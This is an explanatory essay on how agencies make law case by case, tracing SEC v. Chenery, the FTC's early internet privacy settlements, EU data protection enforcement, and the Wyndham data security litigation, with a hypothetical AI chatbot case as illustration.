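# How Regulators Build Legal Doctrine Case by Case in New Technologies, from Internet Privacy to AI

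## How agencies make law by deciding individual cases

Regulatory agencies are public bodies that enforce statutes in a particular field, such as securities trading, labor relations or consumer protection. Legislatures tend to write those statutes in broad terms, often decades before the products that agencies end up applying them to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency of the United States, polices websites, data brokers and chatbots under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful. In the European Union, national regulators apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has required companies to handle personal data lawfully and fairly since May 2018. Neither text mentions language models. Very often, agency staff examining a single company have to work out from a few general words whether it may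 train one on its customers' messages.

Legal doctrine is the body of meaning that builds up as people apply a general rule to particular facts. Courts produced most of the doctrine in older fields such as contract and negligence. In new technologies, agencies usually act before courts do, and much of what companies take to be the law on data or AI consists of regulators' past actions against other companies.

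### The choice between rules and cases

An agency can make law in two ways. In rulemaking, it issues a general rule in advance, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments. In adjudication, it decides whether one party's conduct complied with the statute, and it can apply the principle behind that decision in later cases.

The leading American authority on the choice between making rules and deciding individual cases is the Supreme Court's 1947 decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* The case grew out of the reorganization of a utility holding company, Federal Water Service Corporation, which needed the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of securities markets. While the SEC considered a series of plans, the company's managers bought its preferred stock on the market, admittedly to protect their position. Under the fourth plan, that stock would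 have become more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. The managers had committed no fraud and hidden nothing, and no rule forbade the purchases. The SEC nonetheless refused to approve the plan unless they gave up the stock for what they had paid, plus accumulated dividends.

The dispute went to the Supreme Court twice. In 1943 the Court rejected the SEC's order because the SEC had justified it with principles of fairness from earlier court decisions, and those decisions did not support it. The SEC reconsidered and in February 1945 reached the same result, this time relying on the standards in the Public Utility Holding Company Act and its own experience with reorganizations. The managers objected that the SEC could at most write a general rule for future reorganizations, and had to let theirs go through in the meantime.

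Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the Court in 1947, rejected the objection. He agreed that an agency should fill the gaps in a statute by general rule as much as possible because, unlike a court, it has the power to make law for the future. But an agency may not have foreseen a problem, may know too little about it to commit itself to a rule, or may face facts too varied for any general rule to fit. The choice between rule and case therefore "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency." Murphy answered the complaint that it was unfair to apply a new standard to purchases the managers had already made by noting that every case of first impression applies a standard retroactively, whether a court or an agency decides it. A court has to weigh the harm of doing so against the harm of a result at odds with the statute.

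Murphy's examples could describe any regulator's first years with a new technology. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had petitioned the SEC for rules on how securities law applies to digital assets. The SEC refused, while suing crypto firms one after another, including Coinbase. Coinbase argued that *Chenery* permits agencies to make law by case only in the special situations that Murphy listed. In January 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed, and pointed to the National Labor Relations Board, which has made nearly all of its law through cases for decades. In the court's view, a company that thinks an agency has applied a new rule to it without warning should raise this as a defense in its own case, and a judge can then throw the case out. Courts will hardly ever order an agency to write a rule instead.

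The ruling left two limits on an agency's freedom in place. An agency must give reasons when it refuses a request for rules, and the court sent the matter back because the SEC had barely explained its refusal. An agency also may not use a case to announce a rule that departs sharply from its past practice and apply that rule retroactively. Another appeals court struck down an FTC order against Ford on that ground in 1981.

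Lawson and Postell (2024) think that courts have seriously overread *Chenery* all along, and they note that only four justices supported the 1947 opinion. The usual reading creates a presumption in favor of lawmaking through cases, but they argue that the practice raises constitutional doubts grave enough for a strong presumption against it. Lower courts cannot adopt this view because *Chenery* binds them, and the Third Circuit applied the usual reading without visible hesitation. The Supreme Court could adopt it, and an agency that had built its doctrine through cases might then have to start again with rules.

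### What each route costs

A rule applies to everyone at once, and firms can read it before they act. Anyone who breaks one of the FTC's trade regulation rules faces civil penalties for each violation if they knew of the rule or the circumstances imply that they did (FTC, 2025). But the procedure for issuing these rules is demanding. Since 1975 the FTC has had to hold hearings with a limited right of cross-examination before it can issue a rule on unfair or deceptive practices, and it cannot begin without reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent." This condition suits new technology poorly, because by the time a practice is prevalent, many firms have built products on it. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Solove and Hartzog judged the procedure so burdensome as to be largely ineffective. They cited two practicing lawyers who in 2010 counted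 32 years without a new rulemaking of this kind.

Rules can also misjudge a technology or outlast the one they were written for. Judge Stephanos Bibas gave an example in his concurring opinion in the Third Circuit's Coinbase case. Securities regulations require brokers to keep "physical possession or control" of their customers' assets. Nobody can physically possess a crypto token, so it was unclear whether brokers could deal in tokens.

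An agency needs much less to start a case. A majority of the FTC's commissioners need only have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and the facts are available from the first day, including a real product, actual customers, and a record of what the company told them. But companies get less notice of what the law requires. Bibas compared two complaints that the SEC filed a day apart in June 2023, against Coinbase and its rival Binance. The SEC called six tokens securities in the Coinbase complaint but left them out of the Binance complaint, although Binance also listed them. It did the reverse with three others. A third exchange reading both complaints would have learned that the SEC was suing exchanges, but little about which tokens to drop.

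How far a case binds other companies depends on how it ends. If a company fights the FTC through a full administrative trial and loses, the FTC can use the resulting order to seek civil penalties from another firm that engages in the same practice. It must prove that the firm actually knew of the ruling, usually by showing that it had sent the firm a copy or summary beforehand.

Most companies settle by signing a consent order, which imposes binding duties, usually without an admission of a violation. In the FTC's version, the company also gives up its right to go to court, and the public has thirty days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. A company that breaks a final order faces possible penalties. The order does not bind other firms, and the FTC cannot use it to seek penalties from them, though it can with an order it won at trial. Many firms study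 consent orders anyway, and Solove and Hartzog based their argument for a new "common law" on lawyers' attention to the FTC's privacy settlements. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security*, a critique from the International Center for Law & Economics, questions whether about fifty complaints and settlements with particular companies deserve the name.

Agencies can also publish reports, policy statements and other guidance that give their view of what the law requires but bind no one. Guidance is easy to produce and can appear long before the first case, but readers cannot always tell what is advice and what is required. Solove and Hartzog complain that the FTC never made clear which of its privacy recommendations were mandatory and which were good practice, so cautious companies treated them all as mandatory. Speeches and interviews carry even less weight.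 When Coinbase relied on remarks by SEC officials, the Third Circuit replied that individual commissioners and staff do not speak for the agency.

### One agency or many

All of this assumes a single agency with a single body of past decisions, which is the normal American arrangement. The agency can cite and extend its own earlier rulings. ACUS's *Precedential Decision Making in Agency Adjudication* (2022), a set of recommendations from the federal body that studies agency procedure, reports that many agencies formally treat some or all of their appellate decisions as precedent. A company that loses before the FTC can appeal to a federal court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, so there is a final court that can settle disagreements.

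In the EU, by contrast, each country has its own independent data protection authority to enforce the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Article 55 gives each authority jurisdiction on the territory of its own member state. All of them apply the same text, but a decision by the Portuguese authority does not bind the Austrian one, though the Austrian staff may find it persuasive. Companies appeal fines in the courts of the country whose authority imposed them, and those courts' rulings do not bind authorities in other countries either.

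Common doctrine therefore has to come from above the national level, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the Court of Justice of the European Union. The EDPB, which is made up of the national authorities, publishes guidelines and settles disputes between authorities. Most of these disputes arise under the one-stop shop, the procedure that puts one authority in charge of a company's cross-border cases. The EDPB's decisions bind only the authorities in the dispute, but others tend to follow them because they belong to the board. The Court of Justice interprets the GDPR when a national judge who is unsure of its meaning refers a question, and courts and authorities in every member state must follow its interpretation. But it generally has to wait until a company or a citizen has sued in a national court and the judge there has decided that the point is doubtful enough to refer.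 The EU AI Act, a separate law, leaves this arrangement in place. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, while the national authorities continue to apply the GDPR to the companies that make them.

### Why a case has to reach firms that nobody investigated

Agencies on both continents are small compared with the industries they supervise. In 2012 the FTC had a little over 1,100 employees, 613 of them lawyers, who worked on mergers and antitrust as well as consumer protection. Joel Winston, who spent more than thirty years at the agency, told Solove and Hartzog that it could pursue only a small fraction of lawbreakers and designed its cases to send a message to similar companies. Toby Levin, another former FTC lawyer, said staff would bring a case and watch whether the industry took note. If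 it did not, they might bring more cases or send warning letters to firms doing the same thing.

Precedent matters so much here because an agency may be able to investigate only one firm in several hundred. The fine or order against that firm does little good by itself, so nearly all the benefit has to come from what other firms change once they hear of it.

Thin staffing also affects which cases the FTC brings. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the agency, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring a data security case if there was an argument that the company's practices were within the bounds of reason. This is a sensible use of scarce lawyers, but it means that the agency's cases mostly involve flagrant conduct and offer little guidance to companies with debatable practices, which need it most.

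### Six tests of a usable precedent

A usable precedent here means a decision that others can rely on because it is final, reasoned, published, on the merits, general and durable. A decision can meet some of these tests and fail others, as a hypothetical case shows. A company called Parley runs a companion chatbot in one EU country and trains its model on users' conversations. The national data protection authority opens an investigation. Eighteen months later, it issues a 60-page decision finding that Parley had no legal basis for the training, and fines the company €10 million. Parley appeals, and eight months after the fine, a court suspends payment until it can hear the appeal. Ten months after that, the two sides settle. Parley pays €4 million, deletes the old conversations and drops its appeal, and the authority withdraws the decision.

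| Test | Question | The fine | The settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | Has every chance of appeal gone? | No, Parley appealed | Yes |
| Reasoned | Can a reader follow the steps from the law to the result? | Yes | No, it is a list of duties |
| Published | Can an outsider read it? | Yes, with trade secrets blacked out | Only a press release |
| On the merits | Does it settle whether the conduct broke the law? | Yes | No, Parley admits nothing |
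| General | Does the reasoning fit other firms? | Yes, any firm that trains on chats in the same way | Hardly, the duties suit Parley's product |
| Durable | Does it still stand years later? | No, the authority withdrew it | Yes, while the duties last |

The careful analysis in Parley's case no longer has legal force, and the settlement does not include one. Although the fine made the news, a lawyer for one of Parley's rivals would still struggle to say whether training on chats is lawful in that country.

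Several of the tests have a basis in law. In both *Chenery* decisions, the U.S. Supreme Court required agencies to give reasons. A court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave, and must be able to understand them. The Third Circuit addressed publication by citing an earlier case in which it had refused to enforce a federal personnel office's interpretation. The office had set out the interpretation only in a court brief and an unpublished letter, and the court refused because outsiders could hardly have found out about it.

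The test that headlines most often obscure is whether a ruling is on the merits, meaning that it decides whether the conduct broke the law rather than who may decide or by what procedure. The Coinbase ruling is long, carefully reasoned and public, but it did not clarify which crypto tokens are securities, because the court considered only how the SEC had refused to make a rule. The suspension order in Parley's case also did not decide whether the conduct broke the law.

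Generality conflicts with the chief attraction of deciding case by case, which is closeness to the facts. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Company* (1974), the Supreme Court let the labor board decide company by company how the law applied to employees who buy supplies for their firms, because buyers' duties differ so much that a general standard would have been of little use. That is a good reason to go slowly, but a buyer at the next company learns little from the result. Durability is the hardest test to apply early, because a higher court may later overturn the decision, the legislature may change the statute, or new commissioners may set aside their predecessors' orders.

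### Two measures of pace

Two intervals help compare otherwise very different cases. The first, from the opening of the case to the agency's first decision, measures how long the agency took to state a position. The second, from that decision to the latest court ruling, measures how long firms waited, or have waited so far, to learn whether the decision would hold. For Parley, the intervals are eighteen months and eight months. The second figure means little without a note on what the court ruled on, because the ruling did not decide anything about training on chats. In *Chenery*, more than two years passed between the SEC's second order and the ruling that upheld it, and the Supreme Court had already thrown out the first order in 1943.

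Both intervals can be hard to measure. The FTC generally keeps its investigations secret until it files a complaint, so the first interval often has to start from the earliest public date, which makes it too short. A consent order counts as a first decision on the day the agency makes it final. Normally no second interval follows, because the company has given up its right to have a court review the order.

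## The FTC's first internet privacy settlements, 1998 to 2005

When Americans began to shop and socialize online in the 1990s, no federal statute covered what an ordinary website did with the information it collected. Congress had passed privacy laws one sector at a time. Solove and Hartzog point out that one law protects video rental records and another protects cable records, but none directly protects the data that a merchant such as Amazon collects. The FTC used Section 5 to fill the gap, and five of its settlements from 1998 to 2005 gradually extended the law. In the first, the FTC charged a website with breaking an explicit promise, and in the last, it charged a chain of stores with poor security without alleging that the chain had promised its customers anything.

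### What counts as deceptive or unfair

The FTC has separate tests for "deceptive" and "unfair" practices, and it set out both in letters to Congress after decades of applying them. Its letter on deception (FTC, 1983) listed three elements. First, a company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, so calling a pastry "Danish" is not deceptive just because a few people think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Third, the misleading point must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

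The FTC does not have to show that a company misled anyone. It also presumes that express claims are material, since a company is unlikely to make claims its customers do not care about. This makes it easy to bring cases over privacy policies, even if few customers read them, because FTC staff can compare the written claims with what the company did.

A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC adopted this test in its 1980 letter, and Congress wrote it into the FTC Act in 1994. Financial loss and health risks usually count as substantial injury, and a small harm to a large number of people can. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional harm ordinarily does not.

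The 1980 letter came after the FTC had retreated from its earlier use of unfairness. A 2003 FTC paper conceded that in the 1970s the agency had misused unfairness to legislate against whatever it saw as a violation of public policy, which alarmed Congress. In the 1990s the FTC avoided the concept almost entirely. Its first internet privacy cases therefore relied on deception, and it returned to unfairness only later.

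The 1980 letter also explains that Congress left the words vague in 1914 because legislators thought a list of unfair practices would never be complete. In 1931 the Supreme Court expected judges to work out the meaning through "the gradual process of judicial inclusion and exclusion," but no judge reviewed the FTC's legal theory in any of the five privacy settlements.

### Why the FTC brought cases

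The FTC could have tried to write a general rule on website privacy, but since 1975 Congress had required it to hold hearings on such rules. In 1980, after the agency had tried to restrict television advertising to children, Congress added more steps, including advance notice to the congressional committees that oversee the FTC and a written analysis of each major rule's costs and benefits.

The second reason was that a settlement made later fines possible. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, however serious. Once a company is under a final order, though, each breach of that order can bring a penalty, which in the early 2000s was up to $11,000. A settlement thus replaced a vague prohibition with specific duties backed by fines. But the first offense often cost a company little beyond its legal fees. After the Eli Lilly settlement, the ACLU, a civil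 liberties group, urged the FTC to impose a fine and order damages for the people whose privacy Lilly had breached, but the company paid neither.

Staffing also favored settlements, which take fewer lawyers than trials. The FTC had no privacy division when it brought these cases. The staff contact for the Lilly announcement worked in the advertising division, and the contact for the BJ's Wholesale announcement worked in the financial practices division. The FTC created a Division of Privacy and Identity Protection in 2006, and it has remained small. It had 48 full-time employees in mid-January 2025 and had lost four by late August (Hughes, 2025, *FTC's privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts*).

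The agency as a whole has hardly grown since 2012, when it had a little over 1,100 employees. In the FTC's *Congressional Budget Justification, Fiscal Year 2027*, the chairman asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 full-time positions, 583 of them for consumer protection. The FTC enforces or administers more than 80 laws. Congress gave it $383.6 million for 2026, about 10 percent less than in 2025.

### Broken promises: GeoCities

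GeoCities hosted personal home pages, and by 1998 it had more than 1.8 million members and one of the ten most visited sites on the web. New members gave their names, e-mail addresses and dates of birth, and could add their education, income, marital status, occupation and interests. GeoCities told them it would "NEVER" give their information to anyone without permission. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1998) that the company had sold, rented or otherwise disclosed the information anyway, including the optional answers and details about children, to firms that used it to target advertising. About 200,000 members were between 3 and 15 years old. The FTC also alleged that GeoCities had led children to think it ran a club and contests on the site, when outsiders ran them and kept the children's data.

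The case was legally easy because the FTC applied to a web form the same law it had long applied to advertisements. The remedy was new, and it required GeoCities to do much more than tell the truth. Under the FTC's final order of February 5, 1999, GeoCities had to post a prominent notice describing what data it collected, why, who would receive it, and how members could see and delete it. It also needed a parent's consent before collecting data from children aged 12 or under. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October 1998, while the settlement awaited final approval, and the final order allowed GeoCities to collect whatever the Act permitted.

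Jodie Bernstein, the FTC's head of consumer protection, called the case "a message to all Internet marketers," according to the news report *GeoCities Settles With FTC Over Privacy Violations*. The message was only that any statements they made had to be accurate and complete. Section 5 did not clearly require a website to say anything about privacy, and a site with no privacy policy had not made a promise that it could break.

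### Promises about security: Eli Lilly and Microsoft

The drug company Eli Lilly ran a service that e-mailed people reminders to take their medication, which for many was the antidepressant Prozac. When Lilly closed the service in June 2001, an employee told all 669 subscribers in a single e-mail, with every address in the "To" line and visible to all of them.

Eli Lilly's disclosure was accidental, and its promises were mild. The company had written that it respected visitors' privacy and had security measures in place. The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002) interpreted these statements as an implied claim that Lilly took appropriate steps to protect the information. The complaint alleged that this claim was false because Lilly had not trained its staff properly, had given too little oversight to the employee who wrote the program that caused the disclosure,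 who had never written such a program, and had not tested the program before using it. The FTC thus treated a careless mistake as deception because of what the company had failed to do beforehand. Almost every company that publishes a privacy policy makes a similar claim, so this reasoning applied much more widely than the reasoning in the GeoCities case.

With *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), the FTC stopped waiting for personal data to be exposed before bringing a security case. Microsoft's Passport service let people sign in to many websites with one name and password, and Passport Wallet stored their credit card details. Microsoft advertised "powerful online security technology." The FTC alleged that the company lacked reasonable procedures to prevent and detect intrusions, check the system for weaknesses, and keep the records needed for a security audit. It did not allege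 that anyone had broken in. The chairman, Timothy Muris, presented this approach as policy in the FTC's announcement: "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act."

The FTC did not need to show that data had been stolen. Its deception test depends on whether a claim is likely to mislead, and a false claim about security can mislead customers before any theft occurs. The FTC also charged Microsoft over smaller inaccuracies. Microsoft had told customers that purchases with Passport Wallet were safer, but most customers got the same security without it. Passport also kept a temporary record of the sites each user signed in to, which its privacy policy did not mention.

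### Unfairness returns: Gateway Learning and BJ's Wholesale

Gateway Learning sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products for children. Its privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with the age range and gender of their children. In June, without notifying customers, it posted a new policy that allowed such sharing, and it continued to rent out data from people who had signed up under the old policy. It suspended the rentals around July 1, after earning about $4,608 from them.

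Much of this was ordinary deception. But the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) included a separate charge that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. Under this theory, a company that edits its privacy policy must still handle information under the terms that applied when the customer provided it, unless the customer agrees to the change. The order required Gateway to get customers' active ("opt-in") consent before applying any future material change to data it already held. Gateway also had to give up the $4,608.

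But unfairness requires substantial injury, and the case for it here was weak. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) describes the injury as unwanted mail and telemarketing calls. The 1980 letter excludes trivial harm unless it reaches many people, and the FTC did not state how many customers Gateway's rentals affected. A company that went to trial could have made this argument, but Gateway settled.

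The injury in the BJ's Wholesale case was more serious. BJ's ran about 150 warehouse stores for some 8 million members. The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005) alleged that the company stored customers' card details unencrypted, in files that anyone could open with a commonly known default user name and password. It also alleged that BJ's failed to use readily available measures to limit wireless access to its store networks and did not monitor adequately for intruders. BJ's also violated bank rules, according to the complaint, by keeping card data for up to 30 days after it had any use for them. Criminals used counterfeit copies of customers' cards to make several million dollars in purchases. Banks cancelled and reissued thousands of cards, and by May 2005 the claims outstanding against BJ's came to about $13 million, according to the FTC.

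The FTC charged BJ's only with unfairness, for failing to take reasonable security measures, and did not accuse it of saying anything false. The chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, told a Senate committee that the FTC had never before accused a company of unfairness over weak data security, according to the news report *Congress Reacts to Breach Onslaught*. If the FTC was right about the law, a company could no longer avoid its attention by making no promises, a loophole that the GeoCities case had left open.

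The FTC offered little argument for its theory. Its complaint stated the three parts of the unfairness test in one sentence and asserted that BJ's conduct met them. Shoppers plainly could not have avoided the injury, because they could not inspect a store's network. It was less clear how much of the injury fell on them rather than on the banks trying to recover the fraudulent charges. The FTC pointed to customers who had been left without their cards or access to their accounts, but did not explain why this injury was substantial or estimate what better security would have cost.

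### How the orders came about and how long they lasted

In all five cases, the FTC negotiated a settlement before issuing a complaint. Staff showed the company a draft complaint, and the two sides agreed on an order. The company admitted only the facts that gave the FTC jurisdiction. The commissioners then voted to accept the agreement and published it for comment, normally for 30 days but for 60 in the GeoCities case. After the comment period, they issued the complaint and the order together. Because the dispute was already settled, the public record contains the FTC's accusations but no defense.

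Outsiders could comment on proposed settlements, though their comments rarely changed much. Visa asked the FTC to make clear that Gateway's opt-in duty did not apply to financial institutions. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, sets a looser rule for them, letting them change their policies if customers receive notice and a chance to opt out. The FTC (2004) replied in September that the order did not interpret that law, because it had not accused Gateway of being a financial institution or of breaking the law. It then approved the order, without addressing whether online shops outside the case had to ask for opt-in consent.

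The duties in these orders grew from case to case. Lilly had to set up a security program, name people responsible for it, identify risks, review the program in writing every year and adjust it in response. The company could choose qualified people for the annual review. Microsoft had to hire an independent professional to certify its program every two years, and the BJ's order specified which qualifications the professional needed. Much of the wording in the Microsoft and BJ's orders is identical.

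The FTC wrote the GeoCities, Microsoft, Gateway and BJ's orders to last twenty years, and longer if it went to court over a breach. The GeoCities order ran until February 2019, almost a decade after Yahoo, which had bought GeoCities, closed the American site. The BJ's order ran until September 2025. The FTC checked compliance at least some of the time. In March 2004, its staff told Microsoft's lawyers that they had finished reviewing the company's reports and had investigated possible violations of the order (FTC, 2004). Commissioners can also cancel an order early, as they later did with one against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool.

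| Case | Earliest public date | Final order | Months between | What the FTC added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCities | June 1998, press report | February 1999 | 8 | A website must keep its privacy promises |
| Eli Lilly | July 2001, ACLU petition | May 2002 | 10 | A general promise of privacy implies reasonable care |
| Microsoft | July 2001, consumer groups' complaint | December 2002 | 17 | Overstating security is deceptive even without a breach |
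| Gateway Learning | July 2004, settlement announced | September 2004 | 2 | New terms cannot apply to old data without consent |
| BJ's Wholesale | June 2005, settlement announced | September 2005 | 3 | Poor security can be unfair without any promise |

The intervals for Gateway and BJ's are short because the cases became public only after the companies had settled. Measured from the end of the alleged conduct, they are about 14 months for Gateway and 19 for BJ's. Even so, the FTC reached a final order in each of these cases in under two years.

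### Do settlements make law?

Solove and Hartzog argue that by 2014 such settlements had become the functional equivalent of common law, the law that judges build up from one decision to the next. More than fifteen years of FTC privacy enforcement had produced hardly any court rulings, because nearly every case had settled. But lawyers and privacy officers studied the settlements as closely as investors study statements by the head of the Federal Reserve. Solove and Hartzog think this made the FTC's cases a more influential source of privacy law than nearly any statute.

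They identify four patterns in the cases. General standards became more specific, and the FTC began to judge the quality of companies' practices against accepted norms. It set baseline protections that applied whatever a company had promised, and it began to hold companies responsible for their part in other firms' violations. The early cases fit the first three patterns well. Lilly had a duty to take "appropriate" steps, while the later BJ's case listed specific security failures, including breaking bank rules. Gateway and BJ's began to establish a baseline. The fourth pattern hardly appears in these five cases. The GeoCities case involved clubs that outsiders ran, but the FTC charged the company with misleading people about who ran them.

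The law professor Gus Hurwitz rejected the comparison in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016). He argued that no court had tested the settlements, that they reflected bargaining, and that they gave other companies poor notice of their duties. A company may settle because a trial would cost more than the order or because it wants the bad publicity to end, whether or not the FTC is right. Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and Jan Rybnicek had made a similar case in 2014 about the other half of Section 5, which bans "unfair methods of competition." Their evidence came from antitrust and does not apply directly to privacy, but the FTC relied heavily on settlements in both areas.

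The problem of notice was visible at the time. Within days of the BJ's announcement, the law professor Eric Goldman (2005) wrote in *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security* that it was unclear what BJ's had done wrong "except get caught" and wondered how its practices differed from those of other retailers. Part of the answer was in the FTC's charges, since BJ's had kept card data longer than bank rules allowed. But the FTC alleged that the five failures, "taken together," fell short of reasonable security, so a retailer that encrypted its data but had weak wireless controls could not tell whether its own security was reasonable. The order did not help either, because it required safeguards appropriate to the company's size and the sensitivity of its data and did not mention encryption or wireless networks.

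Defenders can reply that companies did learn from the settlements. When a reporter asked whether the Microsoft order would affect rival sign-in services, Muris answered, "If I were them, I'd read the order carefully." Catavault quoted this in the long comments it filed on the settlement. The lawyer's column in FindLaw's *Website Privacy Policies* advised website operators to take note of the Gateway order. Arnold & Porter's *Recent FTC Enforcement Activity and Congressional Testimony* (2005), an advisory published eleven days after the BJ's announcement, drew the large law firm's clients' attention to Majoras's testimony. She had testified that Section 5 required every company holding sensitive data to have procedures to secure it, if failing to do so was likely to cause substantial harm.

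This is good evidence that lawyers paid attention, though law firms also have an interest in telling clients that they need advice. It is weaker evidence that companies could tell from the orders what to do. Another law firm, Kelley Drye, correctly noted in *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* that the FTC had dropped its usual deception charge, but it began by telling clients that BJ's "was found to have violated" the FTC Act. BJ's had admitted no violation, and nobody had found one. No court examined the theory behind the case until the hotel group Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD refused to settle.

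## Wyndham and LabMD: the FTC's settlement approach before the courts

When a company refuses to settle, the FTC can sue it in federal district court or issue its own complaint and try the case before an administrative law judge. That judge works within the agency, and the commissioners can reverse the judge's decision. The FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham in district court in 2012 and opened an administrative case against the medical laboratory LabMD in 2013. Both companies appealed, and from 2015 appellate judges had to consider the theory behind the BJ's Wholesale settlement, that poor data security can be unfair in itself.

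### Three break-ins at Wyndham

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel kept guests' names, addresses and card details on a property management system, and a Wyndham network in Phoenix connected these systems. In April 2008 hackers broke into the local network of one Phoenix hotel, then guessed user names and passwords until they reached an administrator account on Wyndham's own network. They took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 card accounts and sent it to an internet domain in Russia. Hackers returned in March 2009, and Wyndham noticed only two months later, after customers complained about fraudulent charges. Hackers broke in a third time late in 2009, and Wyndham found out when a credit card company passed on complaints from cardholders.

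In the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Judge Thomas Ambro summarized the FTC's allegations. The FTC said the data breaches affected more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. It blamed basic security failures, alleging that some hotels stored card numbers in readable text and that on at least one hotel system, built by a company called Micros Systems, both the user name and the password were "micros."

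The FTC began investigating Wyndham in 2010 and sued in June 2012 (Raglani, 2015, *FTC and Wyndham Reach Settlement Agreement*). It charged Wyndham with deception, because the company's privacy policy promised "industry standard practices," and with unfairness. All five commissioners voted to sue, but J. Thomas Rosch dissented from including the unfairness count (FTC, 2012).

### Did the FTC have authority over data security?

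Wyndham asked the district court to dismiss the suit. In ruling on such a request, a judge takes the allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Judge Esther Salas refused in April 2014, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC and Wyndham Settle Data Security Allegations*. The Third Circuit agreed to hear an immediate appeal on whether the FTC's unfairness authority covered data security and whether Wyndham had fair notice that its practices could fall short of the legal standard.

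Wyndham argued that the FTC lacked authority because a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimized the business itself. Ambro could think of no support for such a rule. The law often holds people responsible for foreseeable crimes that their carelessness made possible, and Wyndham did not argue that the break-ins were unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the FTC could go on to sue supermarkets over carelessly left banana peels. Ambro answered that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

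Wyndham had a better argument about laws Congress passed between 1998 and 2003, which told the FTC to regulate data on children's websites, at financial institutions and in discarded consumer records. It argued that Congress would not have needed these laws if the FTC already had power over everyone's data security. The judges replied that each law added something, because all three required the FTC to write rules, which Section 5 does not. The children's privacy law also exempted the agency from the slow rulemaking procedure that normally applies.

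### What fair notice required

The Constitution forbids the government to punish people under a law that gives no fair warning of what it prohibits. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never specified which security practices it expected, and that the company had a right to know them with "ascertainable certainty." Courts apply that strict standard when they defer to an agency's reading of a statute or of its own regulations.

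Ambro explained why companies need a clearer warning when courts defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. A court that interprets the statute itself looks for the best reading, which a company's lawyers can predict by using the same methods. An agency that receives deference may choose any reasonable reading, including a more demanding one, and may change it when a new president takes office.

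But Wyndham had given up its claim to the strict standard. To keep the judges from deferring to the FTC, it had told them seven times, by their count, that the agency had issued nothing on data security that deserved deference. The judges reasoned that they therefore had to interpret Section 5 themselves, and that Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. The bar for a civil statute that regulates business is low, and a company has fair notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

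Section 5 met that standard because the unfairness test tells companies to weigh costs against benefits, which for data security means comparing the probability and size of the harm to consumers with the cost of stronger protection. Ambro conceded that some cases would be borderline, but Wyndham's was not one of them. The FTC had accused it of having no firewall at critical points in the network and no encryption for certain customer files, not merely weak ones. After the second break-in, Ambro wrote, it should have been "painfully clear" that a court could rule against the company.

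This part of the ruling depended largely on the arguments Wyndham chose to make. The judges expressly left open how much notice a company would need if a court deferred to an FTC interpretation. That question matters somewhat less since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

### What weight earlier settlements carried

The judges also thought that a 2007 FTC guidebook for businesses, published before the break-ins, could have helped Wyndham see the risk. It recommended firewalls, strong passwords and encryption, but did not state that Section 5 required any of them.

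The judges also treated the FTC's earlier complaints as a warning to companies. Before the first break-in at Wyndham, the FTC had issued four or five complaints that called poor data security unfair. Ambro compared one of them, against the card processor CardSystems Solutions, with the Wyndham complaint in a table and found a close match for every allegation. Both companies had allegedly stored card data in a vulnerable form, allowed weak passwords, failed to limit access between computers and done too little to detect intruders. Wyndham objected that a complaint does not decide any legal question. The judges replied that the commissioners must vote to issue a complaint, so companies with similar practices can learn from it that the commissioners consider those practices illegal.

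The court gave consent orders much less weight. It agreed with Wyndham that the orders, which admit no liability and focus on future conduct, were "of little use" to a company trying to understand what Section 5 requires. It also acknowledged that it might be unfair to expect a company in 2008 to have read FTC complaints. When the judges asked at oral argument whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult such documents for guidance, the agency's lawyer could offer no example. But Wyndham had never claimed to be unaware of the documents.

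This is a more modest role than Solove and Hartzog claimed for settlements when they compared them to common law. For the Third Circuit, an earlier case serves as a warning, and its useful part is the complaint, which contains untested allegations. A company can learn from the complaint only that a court might condemn a practice.

Wyndham settled on December 9, 2015. It admitted nothing, and the district court approved the order two days later, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Trade Commission and Wyndham Worldwide Settle Closely Watched Cybersecurity Action*. No judge decided whether Wyndham's security had been unfair.

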